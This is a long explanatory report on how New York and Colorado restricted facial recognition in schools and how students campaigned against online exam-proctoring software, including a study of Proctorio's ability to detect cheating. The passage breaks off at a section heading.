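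### What the state did to enforce the law

The state already had a rule that should have excluded many of these plans. Since spring 2020 the bond programme's website had stated that the board was not approving facial recognition "or other similar self-learning analytic software", according to Biometric Update's *New York state halts funding for biometric facial recognition system in schools*. Appearance Search relies on "self-learning video analytics", according to Avigilon's sales sheet. The board could have rejected the product on the vendor's own description, without deciding whether it counted as facial recognition.

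Joseph Reilly, a consultant who had worked on more than 100 districts' applications, told New York Focus that the state had rejected at least some plans because their software could violate the moratorium. Still, the site identified nearly 20 districts that had applied for systems in the gray area. Four districts that had applied for Avigilon systems said the state had given them no guidance. One was Otselic Valley, whose superintendent confirmed that the district's software included Appearance Search. She said the school had not needed the feature and thought of the cameras mainly as protection against a shooter.

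New York Focus also found that the state had not audited the technology schools were using. The bond rules do not apply to districts that pay for cameras from their own budgets. They also deal poorly with software updates, since a district may truthfully sign a form one year and find that an update has added face search to the same product the next.

The state later tightened its paperwork. Every district that seeks bond money for security equipment must confirm that its plan contains no facial recognition or similar technology, according to the New York State Education Department's *Smart Schools* page, updated in March 2026. Since April 2024 the department has approved the plans itself to speed up the process. These controls rely on the district's word, so a superintendent who does not know what a camera package contains can give a false confirmation in good faith.

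### The state's report

The law required public hearings, but New York Focus could identify only one, a 24-minute online session in October 2022, along with a comment form on the website of the Office of Information Technology Services. Shultz, the parent who had led the Lockport campaign, said the officials never contacted him and asked the speakers no questions. The office replied that it had met every statutory requirement and had been in touch with both the NYCLU and the Security Industry Association.

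The conclusions of the report that followed were more tentative than most accounts of it suggest. According to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023), written for the state's school boards association, the report found that the risks of facial recognition in schools *may* outweigh the benefits. These risks included false matches, data breaches, harm to students' mental health and the possibility that schools could not afford proper cybersecurity. The report also said that safety concerns "could legitimize" using the technology on visitors, but doubted that it was appropriate for students. It considered fingerprint readers and similar tools less risky, because it is hard to take someone's fingerprint without the person noticing. *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination* (Moreira and Fallon, 2023), a law firm memo, adds that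 the report identified possible conflicts with the federal student privacy law if schools used biometric tools without parental consent.

### The order of September 27, 2023

Seven weeks later the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, went further with an order that forbids every school in New York to buy or use facial recognition "unless and until" the commissioner issues a superseding order. Applying for a grant counts as buying. Districts may decide for themselves about other biometric technology, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and the views of parents. The order keeps the exception for employees who consent, so a school may still use face scans to identify willing teachers.

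Rosa's main reason was the lack of evidence. The order acknowledges the claimed benefits but finds that they do not outweigh the concerns "at this time", because little information exists about real cases in which facial recognition helped to prevent violence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the technology, whereas in 2019 the department had put most of it on critics.

The Associated Press' *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023) and the Security Industry Association's article on lifting a ban describe the same order, which banned facial recognition but let districts resume using other biometric technology. The association counted more than 40 districts that had reported using biometric technology before the moratorium, for purposes such as school meals, bus check-in and staff attendance.

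The order also included limited enforcement. Schools that had used bond money before December 20, 2020 to buy facial recognition, or products capable of it, had to stop using the technology and certify that they had stopped. Schools that bought it later would receive no reimbursement. The order did not require certification from later buyers or from schools that had used their own money.

The order probably weakened the rule for products like Appearance Search. The moratorium had covered any tool that assists in verifying identity from any bodily trait. The order bans only facial recognition, which section 106-b defines as "uniquely identifying or verifying" a person from patterns in the face. Under that narrower definition, a vendor that says its search merely finds people who look alike has a better argument that the ban doesn't apply. If that argument succeeds, the district can buy the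 product after weighing the four considerations, though not with bond money.

### The industry's objections

The Security Industry Association, whose members include Avigilon and Verkada, welcomed the return of fingerprint readers and objected to the rest. It correctly pointed out that the state's report had not recommended prohibiting facial recognition. It also argued that the report had barely examined security uses and had relied on outdated accuracy figures. Parker told Foss that differences between demographic groups were "mostly a solved problem". NIST's results do not support that, since they still showed a wide gap for the ten best systems.

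The association says that in a few months of use before the pandemic, Lockport's system flagged several people who had entered school grounds despite legal restrictions, including sex offenders. If so, the system did part of what the district bought it to do. But the association gives no number, dates or account of what happened next. Such flags also don't show that the system can prevent a shooting, and Rosa had found that evidence missing. In the same article, the association asserts that the system collected no student data, a question the court had declined to decide.

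In the state's own survey, 22 percent of districts said they planned to use facial recognition and another 54 percent were open to it, mainly for security. The association also cites a national poll in which nearly 70 percent of Americans supported using it in schools to screen adult visitors, but that question left out what parents in Lockport disliked most, the cameras measuring their children. The district survey is more telling because, with three-quarters of districts at least open to the technology, lifting the order would probably lead to purchases soon afterwards.

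The association proposed a narrower rule that would allow facial recognition for safety and security, and for student services only if a parent consents. This is close to what the state's report had suggested about visitors. The cameras would still scan every student to find the visitors.

### What a later commissioner could undo

The order has no end date, so it is a ban, but one official can lift it. Section 106-b required a state report before the commissioner could authorize anything, and that report is now done. A later commissioner could permit facial recognition with a new order, because the section does not require another study, another hearing or a vote. Opponents would have to sue to overturn that order. They could argue that it was arbitrary, and the 2023 findings would help them.

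The department has not ruled out a change. In *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools* (WAMC, 2023), Louise DeCandia, its chief privacy officer at the time of the order, said the technology "may be revisited" if it overcomes its problem with false matches.

Supporters of the ban have therefore tried to write it into the statute. In January 2024, State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal introduced *Senate Bill S7944* (New York State Senate, 2024), which did not get past the Senate's education committee. The next version passed the Senate on June 12, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to banning the use of biometric identifying technology in schools* (2025). It then went to the Assembly's education committee, which did not send it to a vote.

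The current version is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026). It would delete the July 2022 date, the commissioner's power to authorize the technology and the requirement for a report, so that only the legislature could end the prohibition. The NYCLU's *Biometrics in Schools Ban* says the bill would "codify and expand" Rosa's order. It would expand the order considerably by forbidding all biometric technology again and withdrawing the choice that districts received in 2023. A new exception would let teachers, administrators and students log into devices with a fingerprint, but it is unclear whether that would cover a lunch till. The bill would restore the broad definition for products like Appearance Search, but it would not add a penalty, a private right of action or any duty on vendors.

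The Senate passed the bill by 38 votes to 22 on June 1, 2026, a narrower margin than the 46 to 14 vote in 2020, and it went to the Assembly's education committee the same day (LegiScan, *NY S09643*, 2026). The legislature finished its session that week (Roy, *Legislature concludes for '26*, 2026). The chambers' roles were reversed in 2019, when the Assembly approved the moratorium and the Senate ran out of time. Rosa's order may have made the matter seem less urgent, since schools are not openly installing the cameras that alarmed parents in 2020. Unless the Assembly passes the bill before the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026, its sponsors will have to start again in January.

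## Colorado: a temporary ban replaced by a law with exceptions

In 2022 Colorado barred its schools from signing new contracts for facial recognition until July 1, 2025. Delay had kept New York's moratorium in force, but in Colorado it favoured the technology's supporters, because the restriction would expire unless the legislature acted. In April 2025 the legislature passed a new law with no end date, but that law lets any district buy facial recognition cameras for three safety purposes.

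### The 2022 law

The school moratorium was a small part of an act that mainly regulates facial recognition in state and local government. Agencies must declare what they want the technology for and have people review important decisions based on it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022). The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Contracting for facial recognition service by schools prohibited* barred school districts and charter schools from signing a contract with any vendor for a facial recognition service.

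The section imposing the moratorium was set to be repealed in July 2025. It exempted contracts signed before August 10, 2022, when the act took effect, and renewals of those contracts, so a district that had bought early could keep its system for as long as the moratorium lasted. It also exempted phones, tablets and similar consumer products. The section set no penalty and created no private right of action.

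The bill was stricter when introduced. The title of that version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Personal Identifying Data*, refers to prohibiting public schools from using facial recognition, while the enacted version prohibited only new contracts. The original wording could have forced districts to switch off systems they already had, as New York's law did in Lockport.

But Colorado defined the technology broadly, to include software that analyzes facial features to help identify, verify or persistently track people. A vendor whose product follows a student from camera to camera without naming them would therefore find it harder to claim an exemption in Colorado than under New York's 2023 order.

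### Who pushed for it

No campaign like Lockport's preceded the Colorado act. Senator Chris Hansen, a Denver Democrat, led the bill with three other legislators. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB22-113* (2022) lists the supporters at the Senate hearing as Professor Margot Kaminski and two other people who spoke on their own behalf. The Security Industry Association opposed the bill at both the Senate and House hearings, and Clearview AI, which sells face searches to the police, also opposed it in the House. Neither hearing's witness list includes the ACLU or a teachers' union, although either may have lobbied in private.

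Hansen wanted to avoid "high error rates", the Denver Gazette (2022) reported, and he later said legislators had seen evidence of cameras misidentifying students, particularly students of colour. He did not want a permanent ban. "This is not about prohibition," he said in FindBiometrics' *Colorado Lawmakers Propose Stricter Facial Recognition Regulations*, which suggested the state might allow the technology in schools with safeguards after the pause. Both chambers passed the final bill by wide margins on May 11, 2022, and the governor signed it on June 8.

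### What districts did during the pause

The grandfather clause protected Cheyenne Mountain, a district of eight schools in Colorado Springs. Its nearly 400 Verkada cameras can match faces against uploaded photographs and find people by their clothing, according to Government Technology's *Some Colorado Schools Implement Controversial AI Surveillance*. Greg Miller, the district's technology director, said the district does not keep students' photographs in the system for staff to watch, except those of children at risk, such as a preschooler who runs off.

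By early 2025 about 12 districts were using facial recognition, according to Chalkbeat's *Privacy or safety?* (2025). Colorado has 178 districts, so the moratorium had probably kept the technology out of most of them. But the chief information officer of the Cherry Creek School District told Government Technology in 2024 that districts across the state were eager for the restriction to end. He wanted to use facial recognition to find a student at once after a tip that the student might be considering self-harm.

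### Where the exceptions came from

The 2022 act also created a task force to study facial recognition and report to the legislature every October. Its members included the ACLU of Colorado, the Security Industry Association, the state's school boards association, the police chiefs' association and the attorney general's office. No member represented parents, students or teachers. The task force had met three times by December 2023, and its first annual report contained no findings or recommendations (Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services, 2023).

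School districts used the task force effectively to seek exemptions. In December 2023, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Staff Summary of Meeting* (2023), three representatives of St. Vrain Valley Schools, based in Longmont, asked the task force to exempt emergencies and classroom use. The following March the task force discussed wording from an association of school executives and an association of school boards. Their *Draft Proposed Language* exempted software that a school board had approved as part of the curriculum. It also exempted face analysis when someone threatens a school, a student goes missing, or a person the district has barred seems likely to return.

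The present law is based on those categories, but the associations' draft was more generous to schools. It would have excluded these uses from the definition of facial recognition, so the statute would have set no conditions on them. A 2024 bill included the exceptions when the legislature's technology committee proposed it, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2024). The legislature later narrowed the bill to creating a new task force on artificial intelligence. That left the school question for 2025, the last session before the moratorium expired.

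### Was the 2025 bill a complete prohibition?

Senators Lindsey Daugherty, a Democrat, and Paul Lundeen, the Republican minority leader, introduced Senate Bill 25-143 with Representatives Michael Carter, a Democrat, and Ryan Armagost, a Republican. The Security Industry Association's *New Colorado Bill Approves Use of Facial Recognition Technology for School Security* (2025) claims that the bill "as originally drafted" would have completely banned facial recognition in schools, and that it changed after educators and industry pressed for revisions. Biometric Update's *Colorado moves to regulate FRT in schools with groundbreaking legislation* repeats the claim.

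The introduced text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-143* (2025) contradicts that claim, because it already exempted existing contracts, curriculum software and the three safety situations. On February 19, 2025, a week before the first hearing, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-143* (2025) concluded that this version "expands the exceptions" in existing law. An unpublished draft may have been stricter, but the exceptions had been under discussion for a year, and the association's lobbyist, Jake Parker, attended the March 2024 meeting about them.

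The industry had a better argument that the exceptions might not work. The bill as introduced required a school to turn the system off as soon as it had identified the person it was looking for. Suppose a child disappears at 10:15 and staff want to know which door he used at 10:05. If the software was off at 10:05, it may have no face data from then to search. A district could have had permission to use the software to look for the child but no practical way to do so. That would have been a serious defect in one exception, but the bill still would not have been a complete ban.

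### The testimony

The Senate Education Committee heard the bill on February 26, 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-143* (2025) identifies no witness as a parent, though some who spoke for themselves may have been parents. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Education Association (the state's largest teachers' union) and Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government, supported the bill. The association of school executives and one representative of St. Vrain asked for amendments. Three other St. Vrain representatives opposed the bill, as did Parker for the security industry.

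Anaya Robinson of the ACLU told the committee that his organization would prefer a statewide ban but that the bill struck a balance, Chalkbeat reported. Angie Anderson, a social studies teacher who spoke for the union, worried that teachers could feel their schools were spying on them and that schools might unfairly target certain students.

Some opponents of the technology rejected that compromise. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Typed Text of Testimony Submitted* (2025), five of the six people who wrote in wanted a stricter bill, and four of them asked for no exceptions. Two sent identical text, which suggests an organized appeal. The sixth, who had worked with Denver's public schools, would also have supported a permanent ban but urged the committee to pass the bill. The organized groups had a strong practical reason to support the bill, because if it failed, Colorado would have no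 restriction on facial recognition in schools after four months.

The districts' best evidence concerned missing children, not shootings. Miller described a preschooler who kept running out of a side door while his class walked down the hall, and said staff could find the boy's last location "with three clicks". Michelle Bourgeois, St. Vrain's chief technology officer, said the software could cut the time needed to identify someone from hours to minutes. These claims are modest and believable, but software can search for a boy in a red shirt and a yellow backpack without analyzing faces. The stronger case for face matching is that it can automatically alert staff when a particular child approaches an exit. The industry association says one district used such alerts to keep a child with special needs away from a busy highway. This is one anecdote, and Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant,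 told Government Technology there was little or no evidence that AI security measures make schools safer.

### How the bill changed

The committee approved an amended bill on March 5 by 4 votes to 3. Daugherty then proposed further changes on the Senate floor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2025) lets some systems stay on permanently and requires districts to write a policy. The Senate passed the bill on March 14 by 33 votes to 1, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) shows that two of the three senators who had opposed it in committee voted yes.

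| Provision | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Barred person | Under a court order | Under a court order or an order of the school administration |
| Missing student | Reasonable belief that the student is still on school grounds | Reasonable belief that the software could help to find the student |
| People whom staff may look for | The person concerned | That person and anyone reasonably believed to be connected |
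| Switching off | Immediately after identification | After the school identifies and locates the person, unless switching off makes the technology less effective |
| District policy | Not required | Required, with named staff and formal search requests |
| Going to court | No provision | Injunction for an aggrieved party |

The changes to the exceptions mostly favoured the districts, while the policy duty and the injunction favoured their critics. By the House hearing on March 26, the Security Industry Association had changed its position on the bill from opposed to neutral, and the attorney general's department supported it. The committee approved the bill 13–0, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-143* (2025), and the full House passed it 63–2. Governor Jared Polis signed it on April 18, 2025, and it took effect that day.

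### The three safety exceptions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 25-143* (2025), as enacted, keeps the general ban on facial recognition contracts but expands the list of exemptions. A district may now buy the software for use when a school official or police officer determines that someone has made an "articulable and significant threat" against a school, or when a student has run off or gone missing. The district may also use it to look for a person ordered to stay away, if that person's threatening or harassing behaviour makes a return likely.

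On the natural reading, a district may buy a system before any of these events happens. Any district can expect a child to go missing at some point, and can justify a purchase on that basis. The law therefore mainly restricts how schools use the system. A school may not use it to take attendance, enforce the dress code or see who eats lunch with whom. It must tell students, parents and staff about the system and post notices at the entrances.

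The exception for barred people is the widest because the school administration can itself issue the order barring someone. A student suspended for threatening a classmate could qualify, whereas Lockport had to leave suspended students off its watch list.

### The clause that lets a system stay on

The law generally requires a school to disable facial recognition once it has identified and located the person. But if switching the vendor's technology on and off would make it less effective, the district may keep it "in an operational state at all times". Even then, the district may not identify anyone, "actively or passively", unless one of the three situations is occurring.

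In practice, that limit may rarely stop a camera from scanning. If a district bars an aggressive former employee in September and reasonably expects him to come back, the situation arguably lasts all year, because the law requires only a belief that he may try to return "in the future". The cameras could then compare his photograph with every student who walks past until June. The district would break the law only if it used the system to look for someone who did not qualify.

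The Security Industry Association quotes the permission for systems to stay on but leaves out its condition. That condition could matter for Verkada, whose spokeswoman told Government Technology that customers can turn its AI features on and off. A parent could therefore argue that a Verkada system has to be off between emergencies. The district would reply that a system that has been off cannot search the minutes before a child vanished, which makes it less effective. No reported court decision has settled this question.

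### Consent, retention and old contracts

The curriculum exception lets schools use software that analyzes faces in their teaching, such as an app in a computing lesson, if the school board has approved the curriculum. A school needs opt-in consent on a separate form before the software processes anyone's face. The form must state what the data is for, who controls it and how long the school will keep it. Both the student and a parent must agree, or only a parent if the student is in fifth grade or below.

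These consent rules do not apply to security cameras, so a student who refuses to let a classroom app scan her face can still have it scanned in the corridor. Biometric Update reported that the bill requires explicit consent for any collection of biometric identifiers, but the text requires it only under the curriculum exception.

Schools and their contractors may keep a person's biometric identifier for no more than eighteen months. This is the only data limit that clearly covers every system, old or new. If a camera system stores a new template each time a student passes, though, deleting old templates makes little difference while she attends regularly, because the system will always have recent ones.

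The law also exempts any contract in effect on April 18, 2025. Daugherty had told Chalkbeat that the sponsors wanted to limit how the dozen or so districts with existing systems used them, but the text does this poorly. The duty to post notices applies to schools that hold a contract under the new safety exception. The rules on searching and on switching the software off apply when a school uses it for one of the three situations. A district with an older contract can argue that neither set of rules governs its other uses, although the duty to write a policy seems to cover it. Unlike the 2022 exemption, the new one does not mention renewals. It appears to replace the earlier wording, in which case a district may lose its protection when its contract runs out.

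### The right to seek an injunction

An "aggrieved party" who has cause to believe that a school, a school employee or a contractor is violating the law may ask a state court for a temporary restraining order or an injunction. The court can stop the practice, restore an injured person to their original position and prevent anyone from profiting unjustly from the violation. This private right of action, which New York's section 106-b lacks, covers vendors as well as schools. It was not in the introduced bill, and it was the biggest gain that supporters of a strict law made during the session.

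Suing under the section would be difficult. It sets no fines or fixed damages and does not provide for legal fees, so a family would need money to pay a lawyer or one willing to work for free. The family would also need some sign of misuse. Parents can see a notice at the school entrance, but the law does not require a district to publish its search requests or report them to the state, so only the district might have a record of an improper search. According to the legislature's staff, the state education department's role is to offer guidance.

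### Two claims of victory

The ACLU of Colorado marks the bill as "Won: new law" in *SB25-143 Extend Prohibition on School Facial Recognition* (2025), while the industry association announced in a headline that the state had approved facial recognition for school security. Both claims are defensible because the two groups are making different comparisons.

Without the bill, Colorado schools could have bought facial recognition for any purpose from July 2025, so the ACLU gained a good deal by winning permanent limits on purpose, compulsory notices and a way to go to court. But the bill was a loss compared with the moratorium, because districts that could not sign a contract in March 2025 could sign one in May. The ACLU's summary says the bill prohibits processing biometric identifiers without consent, which is true only of classroom software.

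The industry regained a market that the 2022 law had closed and got the clause it needed on permanent operation. But it would have faced fewer restrictions if the bill had failed, which is probably why it opposed the bill even though the text already contained the main exceptions its customers had requested.

The association also overstates what schools may do. It argues that face scans for entry to places such as athletic facilities remain legal because the 2022 act excludes systems that control access to a "secure area". In its summary of the act, the Colorado General Assembly describes that exclusion as covering the sterile area of an airport and lists it among the exemptions for government agencies, separately from the school prohibition. A school that relied on the association's reading would take a legal risk.

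### What districts have done since

Officials at St. Vrain Valley Schools had fought for the exceptions since 2023. The district asked vendors for camera proposals in November 2024, before the law changed, and a committee unanimously chose Verkada for a trial. According to the district's *Notice of Regular Meeting and Agenda* (2026), the trial succeeded and the district decided to install the system throughout its schools. In February 2026, staff asked the board to approve a first contract, worth up to $199,675, for the district's administrative building.

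The contract was on the consent agenda, where boards usually approve routine items together without debate. The memo on the contract and the annual safety report presented at the same meeting do not mention facial recognition or a policy for its use, and they do not show whether St. Vrain has turned that feature on. If it has, it must have a policy and post notices at its schools. If not, it can turn the feature on later with much less public attention than a new purchase would attract.

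No Colorado district has drawn wide notice for a policy adopted under the new law, and no lawsuit seeking an injunction under it had become prominent by December 2026. The lack of prominent lawsuits is weak evidence that districts are complying, since a family would have to discover a violation before suing.

Districts can still be stricter than the state. The Boulder Valley School District's *Video Surveillance Procedures Regulation* states that "under no circumstances" will students or staff be subject to facial recognition, location tracking or biometric surveillance. The rule predates the 2025 law and has no exception for threats or missing children, though the district can change it.

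## Exam-proctoring software: campaigns to make universities drop it

A university can stop using proctoring software without waiting for a legislature, by letting its licence expire. Students therefore took their objections to their own administrators, mostly through online petitions that began in 2020. Some universities dropped the software within a year, but many kept it, and the number of signatures had little to do with the result.

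### Petitions and outcomes

Zhang, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in September 2020, listed some of the larger petitions and said there were hundreds more. Most of the counts below come from that list.

| University | Signatures | What the university did |
|---|---|---|
| City University of New York (CUNY) | Close to 28,000 | Told faculty they could not force students to use proctoring, but kept it available |
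| Florida International | Over 7,200 | No known change |
| Texas at Dallas | Over 6,300 | No known change |
| Tilburg, Netherlands | Over 5,000 | Went ahead with Proctorio on a limited scale |
| California State, Fullerton | Over 4,500 | No known change; students were still protesting in early 2021 |
| Colorado Boulder | Over 1,100 | Kept its campus-wide licence until August 2024 |
| Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Over 1,000 | Let its emergency licence lapse after summer 2021 |
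| Miami University, Ohio | Over 400 | No known change |

Students at the University of Regina in Canada and the University of Central Florida also petitioned, but neither campaign is known to have changed anything.

The CUNY petition began after a student at Baruch College complained on Reddit about having to pay $15 for Proctorio, one of the most widely used proctoring products. According to Digital Trends' *As college resumes, students protest against invasive proctoring apps*, the university never formally answered the petition, but announced its rule against compulsory proctoring in an email a few days after it appeared. Meanwhile, the university was negotiating with two more proctoring companies, and students reported that some professors still insisted on proctoring. Students who wanted to refuse had to tell the person who would grade their exam. One finance student, who gave only his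 first name for fear of retribution, said he could not imagine feeling comfortable doing that.

Illinois gave up Proctorio, but on narrower grounds than campaigners later claimed. Kevin Pitts, a vice provost, told Inside Higher Ed that the university was not so much "cutting ties" with Proctorio as reminding faculty that an emergency licence was ending. It was still looking for a long-term proctoring tool, and it kept a rival, ProctorU, for some fully online degrees. Soon afterwards, students at the University of Texas at Austin drafted a resolution for a ban. UT Austin Student Government and Senate of College Councils' *Joint Resolution in Support of Abolishing the Use of Invasive Proctoring Software* wrongly cites Illinois as a university that had banned Proctorio, an error administrators could easily have discovered.

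The Texas students had better evidence in their own survey of 828 students. About 42 percent said proctoring software had at some point stopped them from completing an assessment. About 39 percent of students with disabilities believed the software had wrongly flagged them, compared with about 22 percent of other students. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so these percentages are probably too high, but this bias does not obviously explain the gap between the two groups.

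Some universities went further than Illinois. Vice's *Schools Are Abandoning Invasive Proctoring Software After Student Backlash* reported in 2021 that faculty and administrative bodies at San Francisco State University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn had resolved never to use such tools. The University of Southern California dropped one product, Respondus Monitor, but kept others from the same company. These losses were small compared with the industry's growth. Proctorio said it had proctored more than 20 million exams in 2020, three times as many as in 2019.

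Petitions have continued since classes returned to campus. One from September 2024, *Ban invasive, illegal online proctoring software at the University of Utah*, relied on a 2022 federal ruling in Ohio against room scans. Its page is labeled "Victory" but includes no mention of a decision by the university, so the label is weak evidence that anything changed.

### What moved administrators

The Illinois petition was mainly about privacy, calling Proctorio "a complete violation of a student's privacy" and comparing it to spyware. The university's memo also mentioned privacy but gave most weight to "significant accessibility concerns". Software that fails with a blind student's screen reader, or repeatedly flags a student for involuntary movements, exposes a university to a specific legal complaint. One of the memo's two signatories was the campus coordinator for the Americans with Disabilities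 Act, the federal disability law, whose job was to prevent such complaints. Privacy objections had no similar backing at Illinois, which is probably why the memo emphasized accessibility.

Illinois also gave up little by dropping Proctorio. According to the memo, few instructors used it, and Pitts put the number at a few hundred since March 2020. Many had already moved to other kinds of assessment, and the engineering college had its own computer-based testing centre. The University of Washington gave low use as its reason for leaving Proctorio after a six-month contract and a free six-month extension.

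At the University of British Columbia in Canada, elected academic bodies made the decision. By February 2021, after lobbying by the student union (AMS) and student senators, six faculties on the Vancouver campus had promised to stop using the software, according to the union's own *Announcement on Remote Invigilation Software and Proctorio* (AMS, 2021). Five others, including law and medicine, kept it, saying their accreditors required it. On March 17 the Vancouver senate directed every faculty to stop using tools that record students automatically and analyze the recordings with algorithms. *Message to the community regarding Senate vote on use of remote proctoring* (Bates, 2021) reports that the order took effect at once, although it disrupted exams planned for that term. The senate of the university's other campus passed a similar motion.

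Cost is unlikely to explain the restriction at UBC. The Ubyssey, the student newspaper, reported that Proctorio offered the university a free year in October 2020 and that UBC extended its contract in January 2021, two months before the senates voted. The senates' restriction came closer to a binding rule than anything at Illinois because it limited what faculties could do, regardless of who paid.

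UBC's restriction on proctoring software contained an exception for software that accreditors require. UBC's accounts show $46,540 spent on Proctorio in the 2025 financial year, according to a post by Linkletter (2025), a former UBC employee and a critic of the company. The spending may all fall within the exception, but it means some students still sat exams under software that the university is widely said to have banned.

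Press coverage and boycotts had a clearer effect on the companies than on campuses. In February 2021 two California community college educators said they would boycott an online teaching conference that Proctorio was sponsoring. Within weeks, the organizers gave up sponsorship from all proctoring companies. Vice asked the universities and companies listed on Proctorio's home page whether they were customers. Two said they had no institutional contract, and Duke University said it had never had one. Proctorio removed seven logos from the page. Students elsewhere also learned from news reports which universities had changed course, and the Texas resolution relied on those reports. But Illinois, Washington and Boulder did not cite publicity among their reasons.

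Contract dates mattered more. Universities had bought emergency licences in spring 2020, and Illinois and Washington made their decisions when those licences were about to run out. An administrator who agreed with the students, or who saw little use of the product, could just let the licence expire. This helped opponents of proctoring, whereas the expiry date of Colorado's moratorium on facial recognition in schools had worked against opponents of that technology.

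### Boulder: the licence ends, the software stays

At the University of Colorado Boulder, low use and cost decided the matter. Some courses, mostly in the business school, had used Proctorio since 2016, and students usually paid about $22 per course. In 2020 the university used federal pandemic relief money to buy a licence for the whole campus. The licence cost about $114,500 for the 2020–21 academic year (Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi, 2021, *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report*).

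An engineering working group advised against Proctorio on privacy grounds in July 2020, and the student petition followed within weeks, but the university kept its licence. After the source of funding changed, the provost asked the faculty assembly whether the university should keep paying for it. In November 2021 the three-member committee that took up the question, Casagrand and colleagues, found too little evidence to make a firm recommendation. The committee had run out of time to meet students, and enthusiastic users were over-represented among the faculty it interviewed. But members of the honour code board told the committee that they would be uncomfortable finding a student guilty on Proctorio's data alone.

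The return to classrooms did more than the report to end CU Boulder's use of Proctorio. The share of instructors using it fell from 12 percent in the 2020–21 academic year to 6 percent by fall 2022, according to the university's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*. Eighty percent of faculty who responded to a survey said their courses did not need online proctoring. The university's leaders decided before the 2023–24 academic year to let the licence expire in August 2024. The assessment attributes the decision to limited use, rising cost and harm to students' learning experience. It also mentions the 2020 petition, so the students' objections had some effect, though it took four years.

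But the business school, which accounted for 73 percent of the courses using Proctorio, kept it for another year. The information technology office then recommended Proctorio to any other department that wanted to buy proctoring software, partly so that the 2,000 or so students taking a business minor would not have to learn two systems. The students most exposed to the software gained nothing and may have lost money. Casagrand and colleagues had estimated that at the old price of $22 per course, students would have paid more than $550,000 in 2020–21, nearly five times what the campus licence cost.

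The office also said it might reconsider if teaching moved further online, and that advances in AI could bring cheaper products. A university that drops software because of its price has no reason to refuse a cheaper version.

### A product that came back with the textbook

Michigan-Dearborn had decided not to buy remote proctoring and spent the money on staff who help instructors design assignments that are harder to cheat on. But in early 2021, staff found that students and instructors could use Proctorio through Connect, an online textbook platform run by the publisher McGraw-Hill, which had made a deal with Proctorio.

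According to Fight for the Future's *University advocates e-proctoring alternatives, but struggles to remove e-proctoring option* (2021), a press release from a digital rights group that campaigns against proctoring, the university asked McGraw-Hill on February 5 to switch the option off, and the publisher promised to do so within two weeks. It apologized for the delay on March 22, but the option was still there on April 1. The account comes from one side, but it quotes a named member of staff, and the publisher had accepted the blame for the delay.

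CUNY's contract with Proctorio also ran through McGraw-Hill, according to Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen. A university's refusal to buy proctoring software does not cover a proctoring feature inside another product the university has bought. New York's schools had the same problem with camera software that gained face search in an update. A rule about use, like UBC's, would also cover the textbook version if instructors knew about the rule and followed it.

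More than 2,000 parents signed an open letter to McGraw-Hill about the same deal, and two campaign groups met the publisher in January 2021. McGraw-Hill kept the partnership, replying that faculty wanted the service and that many found it "useful, if not essential". The parents who signed were not McGraw-Hill's direct customers, so they could not threaten to buy other textbooks, as a university can.

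In primary and secondary schools, campaigns against proctoring itself seem to have been rare, perhaps because most pupils were soon back in classrooms for their exams. The industry's main answer to worries about younger pupils' data was the Student Privacy Pledge, which the Future of Privacy Forum runs and companies sign voluntarily. If a company breaks the pledge, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general can take action against it for misleading consumers. In its review of 2021, EFF complained that the pledge left key terms undefined and that regulators had rarely acted on student privacy. Companies have therefore had little reason to fear enforcement.

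### Does the software catch cheats?

Universities bought proctoring software to protect their exams, so its critics had a strong argument if it failed at that. The most direct test was a controlled experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, which Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues published in 2021 as *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*.

The researchers paid 30 computer science students to take a mock test under Proctorio's supervision. They asked six to cheat using technical methods they devised themselves. Five others were asked to act nervously, to test whether the software would flag honest people. The other 19 took the test normally. Proctorio gave each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated, although they could see which moments the software had marked.

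Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters and none of the 24 honest students. The human reviewers caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. Several cheaters ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a window, which left the real computer free for web searches. The cheater the reviewers caught had a friend look up answers and read them out over a voice call, and Proctorio had locked her out several times when she switched screens.

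The researchers already knew who the cheaters were, and then tried to catch them by adjusting Proctorio's settings for each one. They followed another Dutch university's recommendation that staff check the fifth of recordings with the highest suspicion scores. For three of the six cheaters, no combination of settings put the recording in that group.

Six cheaters are too few for a precise estimate. A system that caught a third of such cheaters would still miss all six about one time in eleven. The cheaters were also computer scientists who could consult one another, and with no grade at stake they may have been calmer than real cheaters. But less skilled students would not necessarily be easier to catch, because an earlier informal test at Twente found paper cheat sheets almost undetectable.

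The better defence of proctoring is that it deters cheating. Most of the volunteers believed it would, which is why Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo. They also cite a study of two online courses in which average scores fell by 10 to 20 percent after a college introduced a proctoring tool. The most likely explanation is that students had been cheating before, although another study attributed a smaller difference in scores to anxiety. Deterrence depends on students believing that the software works, and that belief may not last once they share their experiences of it.

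Real exams have also produced false positives. EFF reports that ExamSoft's software flagged almost 3,200 people in California's October 2020 bar exam for lawyers, more than a third of those who sat it. After human review, only 47 of them faced sanctions, or about 1 in 68.

### What criticism cost Ian Linkletter

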